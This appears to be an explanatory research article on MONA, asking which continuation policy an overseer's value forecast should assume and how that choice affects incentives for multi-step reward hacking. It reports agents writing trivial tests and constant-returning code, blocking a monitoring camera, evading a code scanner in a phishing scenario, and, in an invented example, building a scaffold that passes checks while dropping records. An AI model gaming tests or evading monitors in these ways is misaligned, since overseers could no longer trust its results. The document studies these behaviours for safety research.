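# Which continuation policy an overseer's value forecast should assume

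## Value forecasts and the continuation they assume

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. The score can come from the final result of a task, such as a win in a game. It can also come from an overseer, a person or an AI model that makes a value forecast, which is a judgment of how useful each action will prove later.

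To make a value forecast, the overseer has to assume who will act next. This could be the agent itself, a person who takes over the work, or an ideal actor who makes no mistakes. The continuation policy is the rule this actor would use to choose every later action. It is easy to leave unstated, but the same action can deserve a high score under one continuation policy and a low score under another.

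The question matters most for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the training method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *MONA* (2025). In MONA, all the foresight that the agent gains from training comes from the overseer's forecasts.

### Agents, steps and rewards

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes an agent that interacts with an environment over a series of time steps. At each step the agent observes its state, s, and picks an action, a. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Steps can vary in length, and an action can be as small as sending a voltage to a motor or as large as deciding to go to graduate school. Farquhar and colleagues treat a step as ending when the agent receives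 a reward or any response from the environment that it could react to, so one turn of dialogue is a natural step for a chatbot.

The agent's target is the return, which adds the current reward to all the later ones:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward for the current action, R₂ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. An action that earns nothing immediately can still have a high return if it leads to reward later, and ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action for that later reward. A chess program that receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end learns to favor the openings from which it tends to win.

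Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward a game-playing program only for winning. A program that also earned reward for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. They think designers should use the reward to specify the goal and let the agent work out how to achieve it.

Credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a late result, is still the hard part of training agents built on language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, says that rewards for a correct final answer drew out the reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, and identifies credit assignment as the bottleneck in training both reasoning models and agents. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a long task mixes decisive choices with actions whose alternatives would hardly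 have changed the result. A single reward at the end does not separate the two.

### Myopic training and the MONA objective

When the discount factor γ is 0, the return is just the first reward, R₁. Sutton and Barto call an agent that maximizes only this immediate reward "myopic". Myopic training reinforces each action according to its own score, not later rewards. On its own, it would produce a poor chess program, because only the move that delivers checkmate receives a reward.

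MONA puts the missing foresight into the score. Farquhar and colleagues divide the reward for an action into an instantaneous reward, r^I, and an approval, r^A, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. If one ignores discounting and writes E for an expected value, the two objectives look like this:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: choose a to maximize r(s,a) + E[all later rewards]
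- MONA: choose a to maximize r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)

Both contain a term for the future. In ordinary reinforcement learning that term comes from the rewards that followed as the agent went on acting, while in MONA it comes from the overseer, who must judge the action without seeing what it led to. In a companion post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call these two sources foresight-via-optimization and foresight-via-reward. They concede that people generally don't use foresight-via-reward when they do reinforcement learning "properly". It goes against Sutton and Barto's advice, because an overseer who approves of individual steps is telling the agent how to do the job.

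An agent that gets its foresight only from approval is easier to control, because it has no training incentive to follow a plan whose merits the overseer cannot see. The drawback is that some of those plans are excellent. When the Go program AlphaGo played the grandmaster Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked to top players like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could hardly have produced that move, since the foresight behind it surprised human experts. They intended the method for later systems whose strategies people would be unable to evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

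### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. It arises when measured reward, which is what the training signal rewards, differs from intended reward, which is what the designers want. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two forms. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot echoes a user's opinion and the user rates the reply highly. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy needs at least two steps to earn the high return.

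One of their experiments shows how the multi-step form develops. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, worked on programming problems in two steps. It first wrote tests for a solution, which another copy of the model scored for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote the solution and earned reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, and then code that passed them without solving the full problem. The model earned high reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests.

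Easy tests increase the agent's reward only in the second step, when it writes the code; in the first step, thorough tests would score just as well. MONA used the same scores but did not use the reward for the code to train the agent's test writing. Its agent received less measured reward but did better on the separate tests.

In the same task, the agent could also hack the tests within one step by writing a long if-else statement that returned the expected answer to each, and Farquhar, Lindner and Shah saw this happen in some cases. Myopic training does nothing to prevent this. They are betting that overseers can judge single actions more easily than long sequences, and that a single action can do less harm. A theorem in the paper shows that an ordinary agent picking an action has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the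 immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by impressing the overseer. MONA also doesn't guarantee that multi-step hacks disappear, because each step of one might happen to look good by itself.

The starkest figures come from Camera Dropbox, a small grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. The agent can hack the task by blocking the camera's view and pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses the original team's released data and reports a final hacking rate of 91.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.0% for MONA, with the intended behavior in 7.7% and 99.9% of cases, respectively. MONA had exact approval scores in those runs. When Heath replaced them with scores from a learned model, the best run showed no hacking but only 11.9% intended behavior. That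 run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so too little training probably explains the result. How much foresight a learned overseer can supply is still an open question.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Farquhar and colleagues trace the idea to Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014), which imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh seldom has to rate anything, so he can oversee many such agents. An action must look good to both Hugh and Arthur, so the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be.

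Christiano liked the way such a system fails. If its overseer rates carelessly, the agent just does mediocre work and somebody notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has reason to hide the problem.

Christiano proposes that Hugh should rate one action higher than another if he expects it to have better consequences. The size of the difference matters too. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, Arthur drives across, since driving is very probably the best action. Hugh therefore has to mark down risky behavior, or give a very bad rating to crossing a bridge that collapses. The essay does not specify who Hugh should assume will act after the crossing, although the consequences of crossing depend on what that actor does.

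In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) developed training algorithms that use approval. They reasoned that approval already accounts for long-term consequences, so an algorithm should treat it as a reward and set γ to 0. Their main concern was tampering, such as an agent pressing a button to raise its own scores. To address this, they drew two actions independently from the agent's policy, carried out one, and asked for feedback on the other. Pressing the button then inflates the score of whichever action the feedback concerns, so on average training does not favor pressing it.

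Uesato and colleagues handled the continuation by assuming, in their theory, that the user knows the environment well enough that an agent maximizing approval at each step also maximizes the true return. Their experiments used synthetic approval that met this condition.

Farquhar and colleagues describe Christiano's target as similar to theirs and present MONA as a formal version that experiments can test. Christiano lets Hugh use hindsight, but MONA is stricter and does not let the overseer look at what the agent's action caused. The MONA objective does not specify a continuation policy either, although the paper lists six ways to construct approval, which vary in whose continuation the overseer considers.

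### Why an action has no value until a policy is named

Let μ stand for a continuation policy. The Q-value Q^μ(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and then following μ. Sutton and Barto define the value of an action only relative to a policy, because future rewards depend on which actions follow.

They illustrate the point with golf, where each stroke gives a reward of -1. If the player only uses a putter, a ball in a sand trap has a value of minus infinity, because putting never gets it out. If the player can also use a club that gets the ball out, the same position has a small negative value.

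Separating the first reward from the rest shows where μ enters:

Q^μ(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V^μ(s′)]

Here s′ is the next situation and V^μ(s′) is the expected total reward from there onward under μ, again ignoring discounting. The immediate reward is the same whichever policy follows, so only the second term depends on μ. In the MONA objective, approval takes the place of that term. The question "how useful will this action be later?" can therefore have as many correct answers as there are continuation policies, and an overseer who answers it has assumed one of those policies, knowingly or not.

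Farquhar and colleagues had to choose a continuation policy explicitly when they computed approval by formula. In Camera Dropbox, they derived approval from the value function of a policy that performs the task without hacking. Their proofs about how well MONA can perform also specify a particular policy.

The advantage, A^μ(s,a) = Q^μ(s,a) − V^μ(s), measures how much better an action is than μ's average action in the same situation. V^μ(s) does not vary with the action, so advantages and Q-values rank the actions available in a situation in the same order. An overseer who scores "improvement" instead of "usefulness" still has to assume a continuation policy μ, because both terms of the advantage depend on it.

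Ordinary reinforcement learning can leave the continuation policy μ implicit. In its basic form, the agent learns from what followed when it kept acting, so μ is the agent's own policy at the time. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the return following an action also reflects the actions after it, which makes estimates of a single step's worth unreliable even in this setting. Its method gives such an estimate less weight when most of the variation in returns comes from later events. MONA discards the later rewards and with them the default choice of μ, so the overseer has to supply another.

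### An example: three ways to start a data pipeline

The following case and all its numbers are invented. An agent is building a data pipeline, a program that collects records from several sources, cleans them and stores them. It can take one of three steps next:

- Step A is a plain, documented script.
- Step B is a compact scaffold that only the agent can use.
- Step C is an ambitious rewrite of the whole system.

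Suppose the reward is 1 if the finished pipeline passes its automated checks and 0 if it fails, with no other rewards and no discounting. Then the Q-value of each step is the probability that the pipeline passes, which the table calls measured success.

| Measured success | A human continues | The current agent continues | An ideal actor continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step A: plain script | **0.70** | 0.75 | 0.90 |
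| Step B: compact scaffold | 0.20 | **0.85** | 0.88 |
| Step C: ambitious rewrite | 0.30 | 0.40 | **0.98** |

A different step ranks first in each column. A ranks first if a human continues the work, because a human can pick up a documented script but would get lost in the scaffold. B ranks first if the agent continues, because its own scaffold is its quickest route. The rewrite ranks first if the ideal actor continues, because it is the best available design and only the ideal actor can reliably finish it. Three overseers who understand pipelines equally well and make no errors could therefore train the agent to take three different steps, if each assumes a different continuation.

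### Three choices behind one score

A score of 0.85 for step B reflects three decisions by the overseer, and it is easy to run them together.

One question is whose continuation the forecast should assume. If it assumes that a human continues instead of the agent, the score for B falls from 0.85 to 0.20, although B itself has not changed.

The forecast also depends on what counts as success. When the agent continues from B, the probability that the pipeline passes its checks is 0.85. Suppose the probability that it does what its owners want is only 0.35, perhaps because the agent drops awkward records that the checks don't look for. An overseer who forecasts measured reward then gives B 0.85, and one who forecasts intended reward gives it 0.35, even though both assume the agent continues. Naming the continuation policy therefore doesn't settle which reward to forecast. Assuming a human continuation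 doesn't guarantee the intended result either, because a human can also finish a pipeline that passes its checks and drops records.

The overseer must also decide whether to predict the continuation or run it. To predict it, the overseer thinks about what the agent would do after B and estimates the result. Running it is called a rollout, in which a policy acts onward from a given situation. For example, the overseer could have a frozen model, a copy of the agent that training no longer updates, finish the pipeline from B a hundred times, and count about 85 passes. Prediction and rollout can give the same number for the same actor and the same measure of success. But a rollout gives B credit for anything that gets the pipeline past the checks, including tricks the overseer has never thought of, while a prediction gives credit only for what the overseer can foresee.

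The three continuations in the table, two measures of success and two methods give twelve forecasts an overseer could mean by "the future value of step B". MONA rules out scores based on what the agent's action actually led to, but it leaves open who continues after step B, and an overseer can predict measured success as easily as intended success.

### When the agent is the one who continues

The overseer's assumption changes the score but not who does the work afterward. Suppose that in every case the agent takes the highest-scoring step and then finishes the pipeline itself.

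| The overseer assumes that | Step the agent learns to take | Forecast for that step | Measured success once the agent continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| a human continues | A | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| the current agent continues | B | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| an ideal actor continues | C | 0.98 | 0.40 |

Assuming an ideal continuation does worst by this measure. It produces the most confident forecast of the three and leaves the agent with a half-built rewrite that it will probably fail to finish. Assuming a human continuation is wrong about who acts next, but this does little harm because the agent handles a plain script slightly better than a person would. The forecast that assumes the current agent will continue is the only accurate one, and it also leads to the highest measured success.

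Accuracy about measured success may be the wrong goal. Step B leads to what the owners intended only 35% of the time. The example does not specify how often step A does, but A does better than B unless the checks overstate A's success by 0.40 or more. Automated checks could be that inaccurate, but so large a gap seems unlikely for a short, documented script that a person can read. If the gap is smaller, the overseer who was mistaken about the actor ends up with the better pipeline.

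Step B also has the structure of a multi-step hack. The scaffold is worthless to a human, and its high measured success depends on what the agent does with it afterward. Myopic training stops a later reward from reinforcing the building of the scaffold. If an overseer scores B at 0.85 because the agent will exploit the scaffold, the approval restores that reinforcement.

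## Assuming that the current agent continues

The agent that takes one step of a task usually takes the next one too. An overseer therefore has good reason to start by assuming that the current agent will continue, because the forecast then describes what will probably happen.

This assumption also lets the overseer approve plans that they could not carry out. Farquhar and colleagues rank their six ways of constructing approval roughly from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves whatever would help with that. The researchers think this is probably too conservative, because people can often judge a plan that they could not devise or execute. In the second, the overseer assumes that the agent will keep acting, which the researchers expect will often be the right choice.

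The pipeline example shows why, if we add a hypothetical step D in which the agent queues 40,000 damaged records for repair one at a time. A human would never get through the queue, so D is nearly worthless if a human continues. The agent could clear it overnight, and any overseer can see why that would help, so turning D down would waste a useful ability.

As usual with MONA, the overseer must not observe what the agent goes on to do. In the least safe of the MONA paper's six constructions, the overseer plays out the whole task in the real environment, sees the final reward, and calculates approval from it. MONA is then equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning and has no benefit. The paper describes prediction without observation as "quite safe", because the overseer approves an action only if they can see why it helps.

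That leaves open what happens when the overseer predicts well. A standard result about reinforcement learning answers this question, and the answer raises a concern about MONA.

### The policy gradient identity

Farquhar and colleagues trained their language models with a policy gradient algorithm. Such algorithms let the agent act for a while and then adjust its policy one action at a time. For each action a taken in situation s, the adjustment is a direction multiplied by a weight. The direction, ∇log π(a|s), is the change to the model's parameters that most increases the log-probability of that action. The weight determines how far to move the parameters in that direction, and a negative weight moves them the opposite way, which makes the action less likely.

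In ordinary training, the weight for an action is the total reward from that point to the end of the task. This total varies from run to run. Its average, given the situation and the action, is Q^π(s,a), where π is the agent's current policy, because the agent itself took all the later actions. The policy gradient theorem therefore gives the ordinary update as

ordinary update = E[ Σ ∇log π(a|s) · Q^π(s,a) ]

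The sum runs over the steps of a task, and the average is over the tasks the agent attempts. This update points in the direction that increases the agent's expected total reward fastest. It omits rewards from before the action, because the action could not have affected them and their contributions average out to zero.

MONA changes only the weight. Farquhar and colleagues collect complete runs, cut them into episodes of one step each, add the approval to each step's reward, and then apply the usual policy gradient update to the pieces:

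MONA update = E[ Σ ∇log π(a|s) · (r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)) ]

Suppose the overseer assumes the current agent will continue and forecasts the later rewards perfectly. The approval r^A is then the expected total of those rewards, E[V^π(s′)]. Adding the immediate reward gives Q^π(s,a), so the two updates are equal. Cutting the runs into single steps removes the later rewards from each action's weight, and the overseer's forecast adds the same amount back.

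Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, came across this equality while working on a different problem. They trained language models to solve math problems and wanted to score each step of the reasoning, so that the models would learn faster than they do from final answers alone. Their score for a step is an advantage, the change in the probability of a correct answer if some policy μ finishes the solution from there. They add a multiple of it to the ordinary weight:

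Q^π(s,a) + α · A^μ(s,a)

Each step score reinforces only its own step, as in MONA. Setlur and colleagues point out that if μ is the policy being trained, the update is the same as with outcome rewards alone. More precisely, it points in the same direction on average but is 1 + α times as long, so the step scores do no more than a higher learning rate would. They also report that earlier automated step scores had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. The work they cite for that figure scored steps under the policy being trained, which may partly explain why the improvement was so small.

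Setlur and colleagues considered redundant scores a waste of computing and avoided them by having a different policy finish the solutions. In MONA, the same redundancy is a safety problem because it means that a method designed to avoid the incentives of ordinary training has reproduced them.

### When the two updates are equal

The equality depends on several conditions:

- The overseer forecasts measured reward, with the same discounting that ordinary training would use.
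- The forecast is for the agent's policy at the moment of the update, so the overseer has to renew it whenever training changes the agent.
- The scored actions come from the agent's own runs under that policy.
- The overseer's view of the situation includes everything that the agent's later choices will depend on, such as notes it has left for itself.
- The training algorithm treats each score as a fixed number and does not adjust the agent through the forecasting process itself.

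Even then, the updates are equal only on average. In the pipeline example, one ordinary run from step B ends with a reward of 1 or 0, while an exact forecast gives B a score of 0.85 every time. Because the forecast is less noisy, an agent trained by a perfect overseer would learn the same things as in ordinary training, but more efficiently.

No real overseer will forecast perfectly. Let e(s,a) be the difference between the overseer's total score and Q^π(s,a). The MONA update then differs from the ordinary one by

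E[ Σ ∇log π(a|s) · e(s,a) ]

If e is the same for every action available in a situation, this difference is zero, so an overseer who overrates every action by 0.2 trains the same agent, on average, as one who is exactly right. Only errors that favor some actions over others affect training, so under this assumption any protection that MONA gives against multi-step hacks must come from e. The overseer must either fail to foresee how a hack would lead to reward, or foresee it and refuse to give it credit.

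Camera Dropbox, the grid world in which an agent can block a camera and push in two boxes, shows how much e can matter. Farquhar and colleagues started one MONA run from a policy that always hacked, and training replaced the hack with the intended behavior. The approval in that run assumed a continuation that does not hack, so it was a poor forecast of what the current agent would do.

An accurate forecast would instead have led training to preserve the hack. Each box earns 1 point, each step loses 0.01, and a run lasts at most 50 steps. Blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes therefore earns at least 1.5 points, while pushing in one box in view of the camera ends the run with at most 1. If the overseer had assumed that the hacking agent would continue, and had forecast its measured reward correctly, it would have given blocking the camera the higher score.

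### What Theorem 3.1 rules out

This result and Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper are both correct, though they seem to conflict. The theorem shows that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later states or rewards, and its proof shows why the two results are compatible.

The proof uses a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows connect each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. Some quantities are utilities, which the agent's training aims to make large. The agent has an incentive to control a quantity X if arrows lead from its decision to X and on to a utility.

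In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, every reward is a utility. Arrows run from the action through the next state and all later ones, and from each state to its reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all these states and rewards. In MONA, an action's only utilities are its immediate reward and its approval, which both depend on the immediate state. The later states and rewards are still in the diagram, but no arrow leads from them to either utility, so the agent has no incentive to control them.

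The missing arrow means that later rewards do not cause the approval, but the approval can still match them closely. Similarly, a good weather forecast matches tomorrow's rain without being caused by it, because both depend on today's air pressure. The agent's later rewards depend on the state it has reached and the policy it will follow, so an overseer who knows both can calculate the expected rewards in advance. The diagram looks the same whether that calculation is good or bad.

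If someone in the pipeline example tampers with the automated checks after the agent has built its scaffold, so that the pipeline fails, ordinary training would make the agent less likely to build scaffolds. The theorem guarantees that MONA would not, because the overseer gave the score without seeing the result. But the theorem does not prevent MONA from making the agent more likely to take step B if the agent becomes better at exploiting its scaffolds and the overseer knows it, because an accurate overseer would then give that step a higher score.

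The guarantee is still useful because it affects how an agent can discover a hack. In ordinary training, an agent can stumble on a trick that nobody understands, earn a high reward, and become more likely to repeat every step that led to it. In MONA, the steps that set up the trick get no extra credit until the overseer can predict that they will lead to a high reward.

Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that learns to make money by sending phishing emails with malicious code. Its developers scan outgoing code and train the agent against the scanner. An agent in ordinary training might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They argue that a MONA agent would not, because compressed code looks no more useful to the overseer, even if the overseer has never worried about compression.

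Their argument works because the overseer does not connect compression with later profit. An accurate forecast of the agent's profits would reflect that connection and give the compressed code a higher score. A person who saw the connection would presumably object to the whole scheme, but nothing about forecasting profit would lead an automated system to penalize it. Farquhar and colleagues recognize a similar danger when an overseer uses a prediction market for the forecast. The traders might work out that the agent will earn a high reward without mentioning that it will do so by unintended means, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve a hack.

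Farquhar and colleagues consider a hack whose setup happens to score well much less dangerous than a search for hacks, because long hacks that look good are hard to find by chance. This is reasonable when the overseer's scores have nothing to do with the hack. But when the overseer accurately forecasts what the current agent will do, the setup scores well because the hack will follow, not by chance.

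### How an agent is paid to prepare work for itself

Suppose the agent currently picks among steps A, B and C of the pipeline with equal probability. Its chances of passing the checks after each step are 0.75, 0.85 and 0.40, which average 0.67. Relative to this average, B is worth 0.18 more, A is worth 0.08 more and C is worth 0.27 less. These advantages determine how training changes the agent's choice, and they push it most strongly toward B. Ordinary training would give the same push on average.

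The table compares this overseer with two others that also assume the current agent continues. Each cell gives the forecast, followed by the advantage in parentheses. The new figures, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| The overseer | A: plain script | B: compact scaffold | C: ambitious rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| foresees how the agent will use the scaffold and forecasts measured success | 0.75 (+0.08) | **0.85 (+0.18)** | 0.40 (−0.27) |
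| forecasts measured success but cannot see what the scaffold is for | **0.75 (+0.20)** | 0.50 (−0.05) | 0.40 (−0.15) |
| foresees how the agent will use the scaffold and forecasts intended success | **0.65 (+0.20)** | 0.35 (−0.10) | 0.35 (−0.10) |

The first overseer rewards the agent for preparing work for its later self. Building the scaffold and exploiting it then reinforce each other, because the scaffold lets the agent practice the exploit, and a better exploit raises the value that the next accurate forecast gives to building the scaffold.

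The second overseer avoids this because it does not understand the scaffold, but the same lack of understanding would also lead it to undervalue good plans. The queue of damaged records in step D is also valuable only because the agent will continue, so an overseer who did not see its purpose would rate it lower. As overseers get better at foreseeing what agents can do, they will approve more plans like D and more plans like B.

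The third overseer foresees what the agent will do and declines to reward it. This option is the most attractive of the three, but it requires someone to notice that the agent drops awkward records and to count that as failure, and MONA is meant for cases where nobody would notice.

Heath built an approval score for Camera Dropbox that works in a similar way. One learned model predicts how likely the agent is to behave as intended, another predicts how likely it is to hack, and the score is the first probability minus the second. A foreseen hack therefore lowers the score. But to train the second model, someone has to recognize hacks in past runs. That is easy in a grid world with one known hack, but much harder when the hacks are unfamiliar.

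It would help to know how much an agent's success depends on this kind of coordination between its steps. Farquhar and colleagues tried to measure it in a two-step task in which the agent summarizes a loan application and then decides on the loan from its own summary. They gave the agent's summaries to a frozen model and compared the two sets of decisions:

learned decision advantage = (agent's reward − frozen model's reward) / agent's reward

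A high value means that the agent gets much more out of its own summaries than the frozen model does. Applying the same formula to the pipeline, with a human in place of the frozen model, gives (0.85 − 0.20)/0.85 ≈ 76% for the scaffold and only 7% for the plain script.

Under ordinary training, the loan agent's value began low. Its first hack also worked on the frozen model, and only later did it find a better one that relied on its own reading of the summaries. By the end of training, its value was about as high as the MONA agent's, around 50%. But the MONA agent reached that value without hacking. It wrote neutral summaries and learned to make better decisions from them. The measure detects when a first step is worth more to the agent than to somebody else, which a newly learned skill can cause as easily as a private code can. An overseer who used it as a warning sign would still have to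 find out why the agent did better.

### The test-driven development experiment

Farquhar and colleagues say their main experiments used the kind of approval they recommend, in which the overseer assumes that the agent will continue, without seeing what it does. The clearest case is the programming task in which Gemini 1.5 Flash first writes tests and then writes code to pass them.

The task used 1,149 short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. Each came with 10 to 20 reliable tests that the agent never saw. The model was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues left room for training to improve it by telling it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. They acknowledge that this probably subtly affected what the model explored and learned. They trained ten agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, varying the random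 seed.

The first reward was for the ten tests that the agent had to write. A frozen copy of the model scored each test 1 if it was both valid and correct, 0.3 if it was only one of these, and 0 if it was neither. The reward was mostly the average of these scores, with small adjustments for the number of tests and their format.

The second reward, for the code, was the fraction of the agent's own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 per character. It counted ten times as much as the first, so ordinary training rewarded the agent's test writing mostly for how well its code scored afterward.

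For the first 300 to 400 training steps, the two kinds of agent improved similarly, but their tests were already starting to differ. One problem asked for a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word in a string. The ordinary agent tested it on single words and an empty string. The MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space.

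After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was clearly hacking. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function, which takes eight more characters. Those characters add a length penalty of 0.016 points, which gave the ordinary agent a small additional reason to prefer the wrong answer. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test ten times and writing code that returned a constant.

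The MONA agents earned less measured reward but did better on the hidden tests. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both kinds of agent had tried multi-step hacks during training, so the MONA agents didn't do better just because they never came across the hack. Since both kinds were also trained with the same rewards, the difference must come from whether the reward for the code reinforced the writing of the tests.

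This is good evidence that myopic training removes a multi-step hack when the overseer's score takes no account of it. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when an overseer forecasts the current agent's behavior. The frozen model that scored the tests had no instructions about who would write the code or how, so it would have given the same score whether a human, the agent or an ideal programmer was going to use them. It gave full marks both to ten copies of the sorted-list test and to ten thorough tests. An accurate forecast of the agent's measured reward would have differed between the two sets, because the agent could pass the trivial tests with one short line.

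A more direct experiment would replace the score for the tests with such a forecast, updated as the agent changes. If the forecast were exact, the policy gradient identity implies that MONA would push the agent toward the sorted list just as ordinary training did. If the overseer instead forecast performance on the hidden tests, thorough tests would probably score higher, because they force the agent to write working code. Farquhar and colleagues ran neither version. Their overseer could not tell a trivial set of tests from a thorough one, and the experiment does not show how much its forecasts could have improved before the hack returned.

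## Assuming that a human takes over

An overseer who knows how the agent will exploit its scaffold can avoid rewarding it by assuming that someone else will finish the task. In the simplest version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve an action if it would help them do so. The continuation policy is then the human's own policy, H, and an action's score estimates Q^H(s,a).

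The overseer scores each new step as if a human were about to take over from there. The agent can learn from these scores even if no human ever takes over.

### Which steps gain and which lose

The plain script ranks first in the pipeline example because a person could take it over. The assumption also favors steps that are easy to undo, since a person who found a mistake could go back. It even gives value to a note explaining what the agent has just done, which might be worth nothing if the agent were going to continue.

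The forecast is low for steps whose value depends on the agent's speed, memory or private conventions, such as the scaffold and the repair queue in step D. It is low whether the agent would have used these advantages for a hack or for honest work.

The protection covers only hacks that the human would not complete. A loan summary that describes applicants of one nationality in more negative terms could sway a human reader as well as the agent. Farquhar and colleagues raise this problem for an overseer who actually carries out the rest of the task, because an agent could nudge that person into unknowingly finishing a hack. An overseer who only predicts would give the negative wording credit only if they foresaw being swayed by it.

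### Why the agent can do better than the human

An agent trained to be helpful to a human successor might seem unable to do better than that human. Theorem C.4 in the MONA paper shows that it will do at least as well and can do better. The theorem assumes that the overseer's forecasts are exact and that the agent always takes the action with the highest Q^H. For a task with a fixed number of steps, the proof goes like this:

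1. Let the agent take the first step and the human do the rest. The agent's action has the highest Q^H(s,a) available. The human's own expected result, V^H(s), is an average of those same Q-values, weighted by how often the human picks each action. A maximum is never lower than an average, so this arrangement is at least as good as leaving the whole task to the human.
2. Let the agent take a second step before the human takes over. The first step led to some situation s′, where the human would expect V^H(s′). The argument in step 1 also applies at s′, so another agent step cannot lower the expected result.
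3. Keep postponing the handover by one step. The expected result never falls. When no steps are left for the human, the agent has done the whole task, and its expected result is at least V^H(s).

A standard lemma gives the size of the improvement. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, prove a version of it that, in terms of rewards, reads

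agent's expected total − human's expected total = E[ Σ A^H(s,a) ]

The sum runs over the situations the agent reaches and the actions it takes there. The advantage A^H(s,a) is never negative for the agent in the theorem. The step scores therefore add up to the agent's whole lead over the human, even though no step's score includes credit for rewards that came later.

Farquhar and colleagues call this a one-step improvement on the human, whereas perfect imitation would be a zero-step improvement. A method called policy iteration would go further. It would work out the values of the improved policy, improve on that policy in turn, and continue until nothing was left to gain. An overseer who keeps forecasting H stops after one round. A second round would mean forecasting the improved agent, which brings back the incentives of the previous assumption. (A human who gets better with AI help would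 also raise the standard.)

One round of improvement misses any plan that needs two unusual moves in a row. If the agent's first move brings a benefit only after a second move that no human would make, Q^H does not include that benefit in the first move's value. The assumption therefore removes support for hacks that depend on the agent's own follow-up, and also for good plans with the same structure.

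The guarantee also weakens quickly when forecasts are wrong. If each forecast can be off by up to ε, the agent may choose an action whose true Q^H is as much as 2ε below the best. Over T steps, it could fall behind the human by 2εT. In a 50-step task, errors of 0.01 could cause a loss of 1, the entire reward for the pipeline. Real errors would rarely all favor worse actions, but the theorem guarantees little on long tasks unless the overseer's forecasts are very accurate.

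Nor does the theorem settle what counts as success, because its guarantee covers only the reward that the overseer forecasts, whether measured or intended.

### Scoring imitators by an expert's future costs

A decade before MONA, robotics researchers used almost the same scoring rule to improve imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert. Ross and Bagnell point out that many imitation methods treat every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. A program learning to drive near a cliff could then learn to drive straight off it, because in midair the expert would keep going straight, which is very easy to imitate.

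The AggreVaTe algorithm scores an action by the expert's cost-to-go, which is the total future cost if the expert takes over after that action. This is Q^H with costs in place of rewards. In a typical round of training, the learner performs the task until the algorithm interrupts it at a random moment. The algorithm then tries an action, hands control to the expert until the end, and records the cost. It trains the learner to prefer actions with a low cost-to-go and repeats the process with the new learner. Because the learner acts before each interruption, the expert has to continue from situations the learner actually reaches. An overseer in MONA predicts the expert's costs instead of handing over control and observing them.

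With enough data and a suitable training algorithm, AggreVaTe's guarantee approaches

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T · ε_class

Here ε_class is how far, on average per step, the best policy the learner can represent falls short of always taking the best action. Theorem C.4 has no such term because it assumes that the agent can take the best action everywhere. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) instead measures the shortfall against the expert's actions. The shortfall can then be negative, meaning that the learner beats the expert. The paper describes AggreVaTe as roughly one step of policy iteration starting from the expert.

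This method is much less attractive when the expert is poor. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) compared three ways to finish a task after the action being scored. The expert (which the paper calls the reference policy) could finish it, the learned policy could finish it, or the algorithm could choose one of the two at random for each rollout. The paper's own method, LOLS, chooses at random. In one test, programs learned to work out the grammatical structure of sentences. The table gives the percentage of words they attached to the correct parent word when the learned policy had made all the decisions before the one being scored.

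| Quality of the reference | Reference finishes | 50/50 mixture | Learned policy finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | **90.7** | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | **90.2** | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | **89.4** | 87.5 |

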